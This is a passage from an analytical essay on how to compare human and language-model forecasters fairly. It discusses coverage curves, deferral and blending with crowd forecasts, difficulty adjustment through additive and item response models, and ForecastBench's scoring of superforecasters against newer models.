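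height of the curve at coverage *i*/*n* = total score on the top *i* questions / *i*

Most published curves count right and wrong answers, but *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that other error measures can be used instead, so the Brier score works too.

The evaluator has to fix the ranking rule before seeing any outcomes, and the rule can use only what was known when the model made its forecasts. Otherwise, someone could try many rules and report only the one that gave the best result. The evaluator has to fix the coverage level in advance for the same reason. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), which isn't about forecasting, committed in advance to four rates at which a small model would hand its least confident answers to another model. Handing over 10% of answers raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, but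 handing over 50% lowered it to 87.7%. If the rate had been chosen afterwards, the paper could have reported only the improvement.

The low-coverage end of the curve is also very noisy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting any point based on fewer than 50 answers.

### Why a raw Brier curve misleads

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. Suppose a calibrated model forecasts 90% on half of its questions and 50% on the rest. Its expected average score is 0.17 on the full set, but improves to 0.09 if it answers only the confident half, even though none of its forecasts has changed.

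*Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) proves that, at a given coverage, a forecaster minimises its average error by skipping the cases with the highest expected error. For a calibrated forecaster, those are the questions with forecasts closest to 50%, so a curve of raw Brier score against coverage rewards skipping hard questions.

A better plot shows the difference between the model's score and a reference forecast's score on the same questions. The table gives this difference for the first version of the 20-question example, with the crowd forecast that scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones as the reference. The model is more confident on the easy questions, so it answers those first.

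| Model's coverage | Questions answered | Model | Crowd, same questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 easy | 0.040 | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| 50% | 10 easy | 0.040 | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| 75% | 10 easy, 5 hard | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 easy, 10 hard | 0.130 | 0.125 | +0.005 |

The model's raw score gets much worse as coverage rises from 50% to 100%, but so does the crowd's. Harder questions account for 0.075 of the model's 0.090 increase.

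The person in the example answered eight easy questions and two hard ones, scoring 0.096 where the crowd scored 0.080. At 50% coverage, the person's difference from the crowd is therefore +0.016 and the model's is −0.010, so the model leads by 0.026. It would lead by 0.020 if both had answered the same questions. The other 0.006 comes from the model choosing questions on which it does better relative to the crowd. A comparison at equal coverage therefore tests both how well each side chooses questions and how well it forecasts. This is useful to someone who will let each forecaster choose, but not to the aid agency that needs forecasts for a fixed list.

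Coverage has to match because a score on answered questions doesn't reflect how many went unanswered, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out. If people answered different shares of the questions, the evaluator can compare each person with the model's curve at that person's coverage.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is its average height over all coverage levels. This gives the model's most confident forecasts far more weight than its least confident ones. With 100 questions, the top-ranked question enters all 100 averages and carries about 5% of the total weight, while the bottom-ranked one enters only the last and carries 0.01%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that one confident mistake can distort the result, and proposes dividing the total error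 at each point by the number of questions asked instead of the number answered.

### A model that chose its questions

Halawi and colleagues tested a system that could choose when to forecast. The system used versions of GPT-4, so the results are dated, but the design is still instructive. It searched for news, summarised the most relevant articles and combined six forecasts into one. The test used 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms, all published after the models' training data ended. For each question, the system made forecasts as of up to five dates, using only articles from before each date. The researchers compared each forecast with the platform's crowd forecast on the same date.

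The researchers first used a validation set of 840 older questions to find out when the system did best against the crowd. They identified three conditions: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the forecast date was one of the first three, and the system had found at least five relevant articles. They then applied these conditions to the test questions.

| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd | Difference |
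|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | +0.030 |
| At least five articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 | +0.033 |
| First three dates | 66% or 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 | +0.024 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | −0.002 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | −0.007 |

The forecasts that met all three conditions came from 43% of the questions. For the first three dates, the paper's table gives the figures shown here and a share of 84%, while its text gives 0.185 against 0.161 and a share of 66%. The crowd was ahead by 0.024 in both versions. The 66% is more plausible because the average question had about 4.3 of its five dates left after the researchers dropped those on which it had already resolved, and three dates would be at most 70% of that.

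Ranking the five rows by the system's raw score gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by its results against the crowd. Requiring five articles improved the system's raw score, but the crowd's improved more, so the system fell further behind. The system had its worst raw score on the 22% of forecasts where it did best against the crowd. A reader who looked only at the raw scores would conclude that the system had chosen badly.

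### Did it beat the crowd?

Halawi and colleagues report that their system beat the crowd when it could choose its questions. They were right to find the conditions for answering on one set of questions and test them on another, because otherwise they would have reported a large advantage that almost entirely disappeared on new questions. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system led by 0.047 on the validation questions (0.199 against 0.246) but by only 0.002 on the test questions.

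The lead of 0.007 under all three conditions is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard errors are 0.005 for the system and 0.004 for the crowd. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0064, which would make the lead about 1.1 standard errors. Halawi and colleagues call the lead significant because they calculate that it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but 1.5 is still below the usual threshold of 1.96.

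They also warn that their standard errors are probably too small, because forecasts on the same question at different dates aren't independent. The 22% is about 865 forecasts on about 390 questions. If each question gave only as much evidence as one forecast, the standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large, and the lead would be about 0.7 standard errors. But the system and the crowd faced the same events, which tends to make the difference between them less noisy than either score. An evaluator can allow for both by calculating the difference on each question and resampling whole questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses paired differences this way to compare models on Polymarket questions.

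Both scores are also close to 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. The system's score was better than that by 0.010 and the crowd's by 0.003. The selection partly explains this, since a calibrated crowd forecast between 30% and 70% has an expected score of 0.21 to 0.25. The result therefore shows at most that the system was slightly more accurate than the crowd on questions where neither did much better than always forecasting 50%.

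The crowd could not choose its questions. One of the conditions selects cases in which the crowd was unsure, so the system could avoid the crowd's strongest forecasts. If every forecast counts equally, the results imply that on the other 49% of forecasts, where the crowd was below 30% or above 70%, the crowd scored about 0.054 and the system about 0.118. If the crowd had been allowed to pick those questions, it would have won by about 0.06, many times the system's lead on the questions that suited it.

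### Deferring to the crowd

A forecaster with access to a crowd forecast doesn't have to leave a question blank. It can defer by submitting the crowd's number, which makes its difference from the crowd zero on that question. Its overall lead is then

overall lead = coverage × average lead on the questions it answers itself

In the 20-question example, a model that answers the ten easy questions and defers to the crowd on the ten hard ones scores 0.120. That is better than the crowd's 0.125, by 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.005, and better than the 0.130 the model scores when it answers every question.

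If Halawi and colleagues' system had deferred to the crowd whenever the three conditions weren't met, it would have beaten the crowd by about 0.22 × 0.007 = 0.0015, for a score of about 0.1475. Averaging the two forecasts on every question worked better, scoring 0.146 with 80% of the weight on the crowd, which the researchers chose using the validation set. An average can use a little of the model's information on every question, including the majority on which deferral would ignore the model.

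But blending doesn't always help. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tried the same weights on 144 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, using the average forecast of four models from 2026. The blend scored 0.200 and the market price alone scored 0.199.

The formula for blended forecasts explains the different results. Let the deficit be the model's Brier score minus the crowd's, and let the squared gap be the average squared distance between their forecasts. The best weight for the model is

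best weight = ½ × (1 − deficit / squared gap)

A blend that gives the model some weight can therefore beat the crowd only if the squared gap is larger than the deficit. The published scores are enough to estimate both.

| | Halawi and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.179 | 0.224 |
| Crowd or market | 0.149 | 0.199 |
| Blend, 20% model | 0.146 | 0.200 |
| Deficit | 0.030 | 0.025 |
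| Squared gap (estimated) | about 0.056 | about 0.026 |
| Best weight for the model | about 0.2 | close to 0 |

The 2026 models had a slightly smaller deficit, but they were much closer to the market, so their disagreements with it contained almost no useful information on average. This doesn't mean newer models have less to add in general. Tao and colleagues gave their models the results of fixed searches, whereas Alur and colleagues' system chose its own searches, and blending its forecasts with market prices improved on the prices alone.

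### Can a model tell when to answer?

Deferral works only if some rule can identify in advance the questions on which the model will beat the crowd. An obvious candidate is to use the model when the crowd is uncertain. *TimeSeek* compared ten models with the market price on 150 Kalshi markets, at five dates each. When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models beat it. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score (where lower is better) 30% below the market's. Its score was 69% above the market's when the price was below 10% or above 90%, and 7% above it over all prices.

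Four models beat the market just after it opened, but none did just before it closed. The researchers therefore propose training a system to choose between forecasting, searching for more information and deferring to the market, though they didn't build one.

These results are suggestive at best. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and only 129 of each model's 750 forecasts fell in the 40–60% range, some of them on the same market. The models also searched the web after the markets had resolved, using filters meant to exclude later pages. Tao and colleagues tested such filters on three search services and found that the results practically stated the outcome for between 43% and 92% of questions. A leaked answer helps most when the market price is near 50%, so leaks could produce the same pattern. Leaks probably don't explain all of it, because at the earliest date GPT-5.2 beat the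 market by more without search than with it.

Tao and colleagues avoided leaks by recording search results while the questions were still open. They also excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90% at selection, which should have favoured the models if uncertainty were enough to give them an edge. All four models still trailed the market, scoring between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts against the market's 0.176. But the markets they kept covered a much wider range of prices than 40–60%, and they didn't separately test the toss-ups on which *TimeSeek* found the largest advantage.

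Another possible rule is to act only when the model disagrees with the market. Tao and colleagues simulated bets whenever a model's forecast was more than five percentage points from the price. When they sold each position at the next forecast date, usually two days later, all four models lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was statistically significant for three of them. They also let one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, see the price and choose its own trades. Its forecasts moved about halfway towards the price, which improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Its trades lost 5 cents per dollar, with a 95% interval from a loss of 26 cents to a gain of 19 cents.

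A model's stated confidence also seems to be a poor guide. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four openly available models, without search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. They measured how well various signals predicted when a model would beat that forecast. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can be confident because a question is easy, in which case the crowd will probably get it right too.

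Models did better, at 0.59, when they were shown the existing forecast and asked how likely their own was to be more accurate. A statistical estimate based on the models' results on earlier questions reached 0.68.

Tiwari and colleagues also drew the kind of coverage curves recommended above. At each coverage level, they compared a blend of the models and the existing forecast with the existing forecast alone, which they first corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. The table shows the blend's average improvement in Brier score across all coverage levels, for four ways of ranking the questions.

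| Ranking rule | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.0025 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted using past results | 0.0029 |
| Model's own comparison with the existing forecast | 0.0037 |
| Estimate from past results | 0.0050 |

Ranking by past results doubled the improvement expected from a random order, so the evaluator could identify in advance some of the questions where the models would help. The improvements are small because the existing forecasts were already good. Their Brier score was 0.0757, against 0.0946 for the best single model, and blending everything lowered it to 0.0732.

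The blend gave the models less weight where more people had taken part. Their average weight was 20% in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 3% in the quarter with the most. An evaluator could use this to set a simple rule in advance that the model defers whenever a market is busy. But fewer participants may not be the reason the models helped more, since busy and quiet markets also differ in other ways.

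Tiwari and colleagues tested the blend on 1,173 later questions they had set aside. It improved the score by 0.0023, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval included zero, running from −0.0004 to 0.0049. They estimate that confirming an improvement of this size would take questions about roughly 1,800 separate events, and they had 947.

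## Adjusting for difficulty when the two sides answered different questions

When people and models have answered different questions and it is too late to give them the same ones, an evaluator can estimate how hard each question was and correct every score for that difficulty.

Adjusting for difficulty matters because scores depend much more on the question than on the forecaster. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on ForecastBench questions. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compared seven models, the question accounted for 85% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% precisely, but taken at face value, these last two percentages imply that two models answering separate random sets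 of questions would each need about 170 questions before differences in skill affected their average scores as much as which questions they happened to get.

Murphy's results show the problem on a small scale. Murphy's system answered ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, while xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the October set and a system called Foresight-32B only the November set. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, Murphy's system averaged 73.3, Grok 70.5 and Foresight 69.3. But the October questions were harder, and Murphy's system scored only 71.9 on them. Half of its apparent 2.8-point lead over Grok therefore came from the easier November questions, and the remaining 1.4 points were not statistically significant. The averages also understated its lead over Foresight, which was 5.6 points on the questions both answered, not 4.0.

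Murphy could make these corrections because the systems had answered many of the same questions. When two forecasters have few or no questions in common, the evaluator needs a statistical model that also uses other forecasters' answers.

### A level for each forecaster and a difficulty for each question

The simplest such model is additive:

score of forecaster *i* on question *j* = level of forecaster *i* + difficulty of question *j* + noise

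A two-way fixed effects model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's level, the question's difficulty and noise. With Brier scores, where lower is better, an accurate forecaster has a low level, and a question on which everyone scores badly has a high difficulty. The model assumes that the gap between two forecasters is the same on every question, apart from noise.

Adding 0.1 to every forecaster's level and subtracting 0.1 from every question's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the evaluator sets one forecaster's level to zero and measures the others relative to that forecaster.

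Finding the levels requires the difficulties, and finding the difficulties requires the levels, so a computer can start with a guess and go back and forth. In the first form of the 20-question example, the person scored 0.06 on eight easy questions and 0.24 on two hard ones, while the model answered all 20 and scored 0.04 and 0.22. Suppose we set the model's level to zero and start the person's at −0.034, which is their apparent lead in the plain averages. We then repeat two steps:

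1. Subtract the forecasters' levels from their scores, and average what is left on each question. This gives the question's difficulty.
2. Subtract those difficulties from the person's scores, and average what is left. This gives the person's new level.

The person's level moves from −0.034 to −0.007, then to 0.0065 and 0.013, and settles at 0.020, which is the model's true lead over the person.

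The ten questions that only the language model answered don't affect this result, because the additive model can fit any scores on them by adjusting its estimates of their difficulty. With two forecasters, the additive model's estimate of the gap is the average difference between their scores on the questions both answered.

The method fails in the second form of the example, where the person picks the two hard questions that suit them best. The two sides tie on the shared questions, so the estimated gap is zero when the true gap is still 0.020. The additive model has no term for a question that suits one forecaster more than another. It treats such effects as noise that will average out, but they don't average out when people choose the questions that suit them.

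Many evaluators use simpler adjustments. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe methods ranging from z-scores, which compare each score with the average and spread of scores on the same question, to the item response models described below. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts each question's average Brier score across the systems tested. Subtracting the average works well if roughly the same forecasters answered every question. Otherwise, the average depends on who answered as well as on the question's difficulty.

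Suppose two questions are equally hard, but strong forecasters answered one and averaged 0.10, while weak forecasters answered the other and averaged 0.20. Someone who would score 0.15 on either question looks 0.05 worse than average on the first and 0.05 better on the second. The additive model avoids this error by estimating the skill of the people who answered each question.

### Every forecaster has to be linked to every other

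The additive model is most useful when two forecasters share no questions but a third overlaps with both. Suppose a group of people answered set A, a new model answered set B, and an older model answered both. The people beat the older model by 0.030 on set A, and the new model beat the older model by 0.040 on set B. The new model is therefore an estimated 0.010 ahead of the people.

Each comparison in such a chain adds error. If both of these comparisons have a standard error of 0.010, the combined result has a standard error of √2 × 0.010 = 0.014, which is larger than the estimated gap. The method also requires the older model to be equally good on both sets. If it had become out of date by the time it answered set B, the new model would look better than it is.

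Without the older model, we couldn't learn anything from the scores about the gap between the people and the new model. Suppose the people average 0.10 on set A and the new model averages 0.15 on set B. Those averages are equally consistent with the people being better by 0.05, with the two being equally good and set B being harder by 0.05, and with set B being harder by 0.10 and the model being better by 0.05.

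In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues say that answers must be "connected". Even if every forecaster shares some questions with another, the gap between people and models remains unknown when no question was answered by both groups. Merkle and colleagues suggest giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone else has answered, or keeping a group of committed forecasters who answer every question.

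Bo and colleagues argue that a statistical model can compare forecasters who have no questions in common, such as a financial analyst who covers carmakers and another who covers telecoms companies. Their approach assumes that all the analysts come from one population with a given spread of skill. Under that assumption, worse average scores for the telecoms forecasts imply that telecoms companies are harder to predict. The assumption may be reasonable for two groups of analysts. But if all the people answered one set of questions and all the language models another, using this approach would mean assuming that the two sides are equally skilled on average, which is what the comparison is supposed to test.

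### ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score

ForecastBench faces this problem in practice, since Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters. Its adjusted score, as Murphy sets it out, is

adjusted score = raw Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

The average difficulty is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It puts the result back on the familiar scale, where always forecasting 50% across the full pool scores 0.25.

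For market questions on the Tournament board, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. According to Dominus, the superforecasters had a raw score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market scored 0.1003 on the same ones. In August 2026 the market's average over the full pool was 0.0769. The superforecasters' adjusted score was therefore

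0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

The market did worse on the questions the superforecasters answered than on the rest, so the adjustment improves the superforecasters' score by 0.023, which is more than their 0.017 lead over the market.

An adjusted score on a single question can be negative. If the market gives 30% to an event that happens, the question's difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 60% has a raw score of 0.16 and an adjusted score of −0.25. The leading systems all have positive average adjusted scores.

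Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with the additive model. The Baseline board, for models without search or other aids, also uses the additive model for market questions. Dominus reports ForecastBench's reasoning that the market price on the due date is a suitable reference for systems that can look things up, but not for models that can't.

Each new score changes the difficulty estimates on the Baseline board, where all 2,987 market difficulties changed over five days in August 2026. None changed on the Tournament board during those days, because a question's difficulty there is fixed once it resolves. ForecastBench stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, which should reduce the problem of outdated links.

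In effect, the Tournament board treats the market as a forecaster who has answered every market question. This links all forecasters directly, even those who share no questions. But it also relies on each forecaster having the same advantage over the market on easy and hard questions. To see why this is a problem, suppose that in the 20-question example the market scores 0.05 on each easy question and 0.20 on each hard one, for an average of 0.125.

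| | Person's adjusted score | Model's adjusted score | Estimated gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 0.096 − 0.080 + 0.125 = 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Second form | 0.076 − 0.080 + 0.125 = 0.121 | 0.130 | −0.009 | 0.020 |

In the first form, the market-based adjustment ranks the person and the language model correctly but recovers only about half of the gap between them. The person trails the market by 0.01 on easy questions and 0.04 on hard ones, and answered mostly easy ones. The additive model gave exactly 0.020 because the gap between the person and the language model is constant, even though neither's gap with the market is. In the second form, the market-based adjustment ranks the person first, while the additive model showed a tie.

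An evaluator can't combine the two methods by subtracting the market's score and then fitting the additive model. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proves that this gives the same ranking as fitting the model to raw Brier scores. The market's score on a question is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it changes only the question's estimated difficulty. The price affects the ranking only if it replaces the estimated difficulty, as it does on the Tournament board.

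### How well the adjustment works in simulations

In a technical report, Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking they knew. Dominus gives the results as rank correlations, where 1 means a score reproduced the true ranking exactly. The last column converts these into the approximate chance of putting two randomly chosen forecasters in the right order, assuming skill and scores roughly follow a bell curve.

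| Score | Rank correlation with true skill | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | about 87% |
| Peer score | 0.81 | about 81% |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 | about 79% |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | about 73% |

The skill score here is the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and a reference forecast's. The skill score and the peer score both did clearly better than the raw Brier score, so even a rough correction for difficulty is worth making.

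To create missing answers, the researchers gave forecasters different samples of questions. In some scenarios, they drew questions whose difficulty for the market was an unusually good or poor guide to their difficulty for forecasters. This is a sensible test, because a question can be easy for the market but hard for forecasters. But these scenarios select questions by a feature of the question, not by how well it suits a particular forecaster. The 0.91 is therefore no reassurance if forecasters may have chosen the questions that suited them.

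It is also unclear how far the result applies to market questions on the Tournament board. Dominus points out that the adjusted score for those questions is a skill score with the market price as the reference, and skill scores did worse in the simulations.

### Item response models

Psychologists developed item response models to compare students who had taken different tests. These models estimate each person's ability together with the properties of each question. In the standard two-parameter version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

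P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The table shows two people, one a unit above the question's difficulty and the other a unit below.

| Discrimination | Stronger person | Weaker person |
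|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Here the gap between two forecasters can be large on some questions and close to zero on others, whereas in the additive model it is the same on every question.

Forecasts are probabilities, not right or wrong answers, so researchers had to change the formula. Merkle and colleagues took the probability that a person gave to what actually happened and put it on an unbounded scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. They then modelled it as

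transformed forecast = easiness of the question at that time + discrimination × ability + noise

A question's easiness can change as its resolution date approaches, so the model predicts lower accuracy for a forecast made three months ahead than for one made the day before.

The model was fitted to forecasts by 241 active Good Judgment Project participants on 133 questions. When 30% of the forecasts were deleted and predicted from the rest, the model explained 43% of the variation in the deleted forecasts. A model with only question effects explained about 15%, and one with only forecaster effects about 5%.

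But the ability estimate is not proper, as Merkle and colleagues acknowledge, so it can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster is right about the likelier outcome 75% of the time. Honest forecasts of 75% average 0.34 on the transformed scale, but exaggerated forecasts of 97.7% average 1.0 and so produce a much higher ability estimate. The honest forecasts correctly get the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.24, where lower is better. The same tendency appeared in Merkle and colleagues' data, where the person with the highest estimated ability made many extreme forecasts and the person with the best Brier score avoided extreme errors. In a comparison between people and language models, such a method would favour the side that made more extreme forecasts.

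Bo and colleagues fixed this by building the Brier score into the model. They rounded each forecast to one of six values from 0% to 100% and modeled the probability that a person gets each of the six possible Brier scores. The resulting ability estimate depends on a weighted sum of the person's Brier scores, with more weight on more discriminating questions.

### How well the ability estimates predict later accuracy

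Bo and colleagues compared both models with plain averages. They used data from the project's first three years to predict the average Brier scores of 130 people in the fourth year.

| Predictor from the first three years | Variation in fourth-year Brier scores explained |
|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues' ability estimate | 39% |
| Past Brier score | 37% |
| Merkle and colleagues' ability estimate | 7% |
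| All three together | 42% |

The lead of two percentage points over past Brier scores could easily be due to chance with only 130 people. The test also provides little evidence about correcting for question choice, because the participants had answered nearly every question.

The 7% affects how to read an earlier result. Merkle and colleagues estimated each person's ability from ten forecasts, then again from 66 new ones. The two estimates correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.59 for Brier scores standardised by question and 0.48 for plain Brier scores. But the study compared each measure only with itself. A measure that partly captures boldness could be very consistent, because bold people tend to stay bold, and still predict Brier scores poorly.

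Weighting questions by discrimination also has the drawback of giving little weight to many questions on which the status quo changed. Bo and colleagues' model fitted 22 of their 157 questions poorly, and these mostly had low discrimination. They included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed, but only seven of the 120 on which it held. The researchers see this as an advantage, because surprises that nobody could have predicted are poor tests of skill. But a ranking weighted this way may be a poor guide to whether language models anticipate change better than people do.

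The small number of language models is also a problem for evaluators comparing them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the precision of a question's estimated difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on how many different forecasters answered it. Asking the same model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add independent forecasters.

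Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* fitted an item response model to data from 1,194 human forecasters. When the researchers checked whether the question estimates were stable a month later, they set every question's discrimination to 1 because estimating it reliably would have required larger samples. With a few dozen language models, many of them closely related, the simpler additive model may well be safer.

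Item response models also don't solve selection by advantage. They let the gap between two forecasters vary across questions, but if every question has positive discrimination, the forecaster with higher ability is expected to do better on all of them. A single scale of ability can't represent a nurse who beats an economist on hospital admissions but loses on interest rates. Merkle and colleagues suggest adding more abilities to the model, or modelling people's tendency to answer each question alongside their accuracy, but warn that each added ability makes the model harder to fit.

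### Is an advantage the same size on easy and hard questions?

The additive model and ForecastBench's market-based adjustment both assume that a forecaster's advantage doesn't depend on difficulty. This can't be exactly true of Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set in which half of the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates expects to score 0.25 on the 50% events and 0.0475 on the 5% events. A modest ability to predict the 50% events could improve the score by 0.10 on each, which is more than the 0.0475 that perfect foresight would gain on each 5% event.

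Dominus used 423,396 market forecasts from ForecastBench to test the assumption that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. If it were, the average forecaster's Brier score would be 0.10 higher on questions where the market's score was 0.10 higher. It was only 0.067 higher, so the average forecaster did better against the market on questions where the market did badly.

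Part of this effect is luck rather than difficulty. Suppose the market gives an event 90% and a more cautious forecaster gives it 80%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.01 and the forecaster 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.64. The outcome therefore changes the market's score by 0.80 but the forecaster's by only 0.60, a ratio of 0.75, even though the question is equally hard either way. Any forecaster more cautious than the market will produce a ratio below 1 in this way.

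Sorting questions by something known before they resolve avoids the problem. *Evolving with Open Worlds* measures difficulty by how uncertain the systems' average forecast was. Dominus sorted questions by market price, which gave the 0.035 difference mentioned earlier between the most and least certain questions. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the difference was only 0.013.

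An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by dividing questions into easy and hard ones:

error = (share of hard questions answered − share in the pool) × (difference from the market on hard questions − difference on easy ones)

In the first version of the 20-question example, 20% of the person's questions were hard, compared with 50% of the pool. The person scored worse than the market by 0.04 on hard questions and 0.01 on easy ones. The error is therefore (0.20 − 0.50) × (0.04 − 0.01) = −0.009, so the person's adjusted score was 0.141 instead of 0.150.

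The error from this source is small on ForecastBench. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' market questions to match the range of prices in the full pool, using the pattern among the 90 strongest entries, and the superforecasters' lead over the market grew from 0.0173 to 0.0179. They had answered relatively few questions with near-certain prices and many in the middle of the range, and the effects nearly cancelled. Even if a forecaster had answered 20 percentage points more of the least certain questions and 20 points fewer of the most certain, the error would be about 0.003 (0.2 × 0.013).

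That calculation corrects for the mix of prices but not for surprising outcomes, which could matter more. The market scored 0.023 worse on the superforecasters' questions than on the full pool. If the superforecasters' score worsened by only 67% as much as the market's, as the average entry's did, the adjustment gave them about 0.008 too much credit. Their lead would shrink to about 0.010, and with the same margin of error it would no longer be statistically significant.

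This is probably too pessimistic, because the average entry is much weaker than the superforecasters and further from the market price. An evaluator could check this by estimating the ratio from the superforecasters' own forecasts, though 57 questions would give only a rough estimate.

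## When the questions change and the human answers do not

The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions all come from one round in July 2024. ForecastBench has given language models new questions every two weeks since then, so its leaderboard now compares new models with people who answered different questions more than two years ago.

### The 2024 superforecaster round

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for a nine-day exercise on a set of 200 questions. Each person first forecast alone on 20 questions drawn at random. About halfway through, the researchers let everyone see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions, and forecast on questions beyond their own 20. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the researchers used the median as the human benchmark.

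These numbers imply that superforecasters chose about half of the questions they answered. The random assignments account for only 780 answers (39 × 20), but eight answers on each of 200 questions make 1,600. Someone who knew a subject well could add a forecast on it, so the median may benefit somewhat from selection by advantage.

By August 2026, Dominus counted 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions from the round. The 521 come from only about 110 questions with different deadlines. Each has eight forecast dates, from seven days to ten years ahead, and five had passed. The next is in July 2027. ForecastBench weights the market and dataset averages equally in its overall score, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as each resolved dataset question.

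Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters had too many questions and too little time, were too few per question, and did not work in teams. The complaint about time has some merit. A typical set of 20 questions required nearly 100 probabilities, and people had only four or five days before the group stage began. Metaculus's Pros answered about the same number of questions over a four-month season.

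The number of forecasters probably matters less. Good Judgment says that even its smallest projects typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question. If we average the forecasts of *n* people picked at random, the expected Brier score is worse than a very large crowd's by the variance of individual forecasts divided by *n*. Suppose superforecasters' forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (a variance of 0.0225). The difference is then 0.0028 with eight forecasters and 0.0014 with sixteen, so doubling the number would improve the score by only about 0.001. On questions with only three forecasters, the difference is 0.0075.

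The objection about teamwork does not account for the group stage, in which the superforecasters shared comments for a few days. Good Judgment was more accurate in its July reply to the parity announcement, which described them as working "largely alone, with minimal updating". It also cited randomised experiments in which the Good Judgment Project's teams beat individuals. Because the group stage was not the same as working in an established team, the 2024 median probably understates how well superforecasters do under their usual working conditions.

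### What changes from round to round

ForecastBench draws equally from each source and spreads questions across topics to keep its mix of questions steady. In 2024, a database of armed conflicts supplied 74% of the available dataset questions, and equal sampling cut its share to about a fifth. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the benchmark's four market sources, had only 18 questions available, far fewer than an equal share would require. Market questions also range from new geopolitical situations to the price of a commodity on a given date, and the balance between these types can shift as platforms publish new questions.

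The time to resolution changes too, because short questions resolve first.

| Time since the forecasts were due | Dataset forecasts that can have resolved |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 7-day |
| 50 days | 7-day and 30-day |
| Two years | 7-day, 30-day, 90-day, 180-day and 365-day |

ForecastBench's preliminary board, which scores only dataset questions, ranks new models after about ten days. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, models join the Tournament board after 50 days. A new model's dataset score is therefore based on short-term forecasts, while the superforecasters' score includes forecasts made up to a year ahead.

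Adjusting for difficulty doesn't remove this bias if models are relatively better at short-term forecasts. Suppose a model beats the superforecasters by 0.02 on the two shortest horizons and loses by 0.02 on the next three. After 50 days it appears to be ahead by 0.02, but once all five horizons have resolved, it is behind by 0.004.

Early rankings can change. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board in March 2026, and that three of them had dropped below it by mid-April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment attributes the drop to noise in a small sample, but weaker longer-term forecasts could also explain it.

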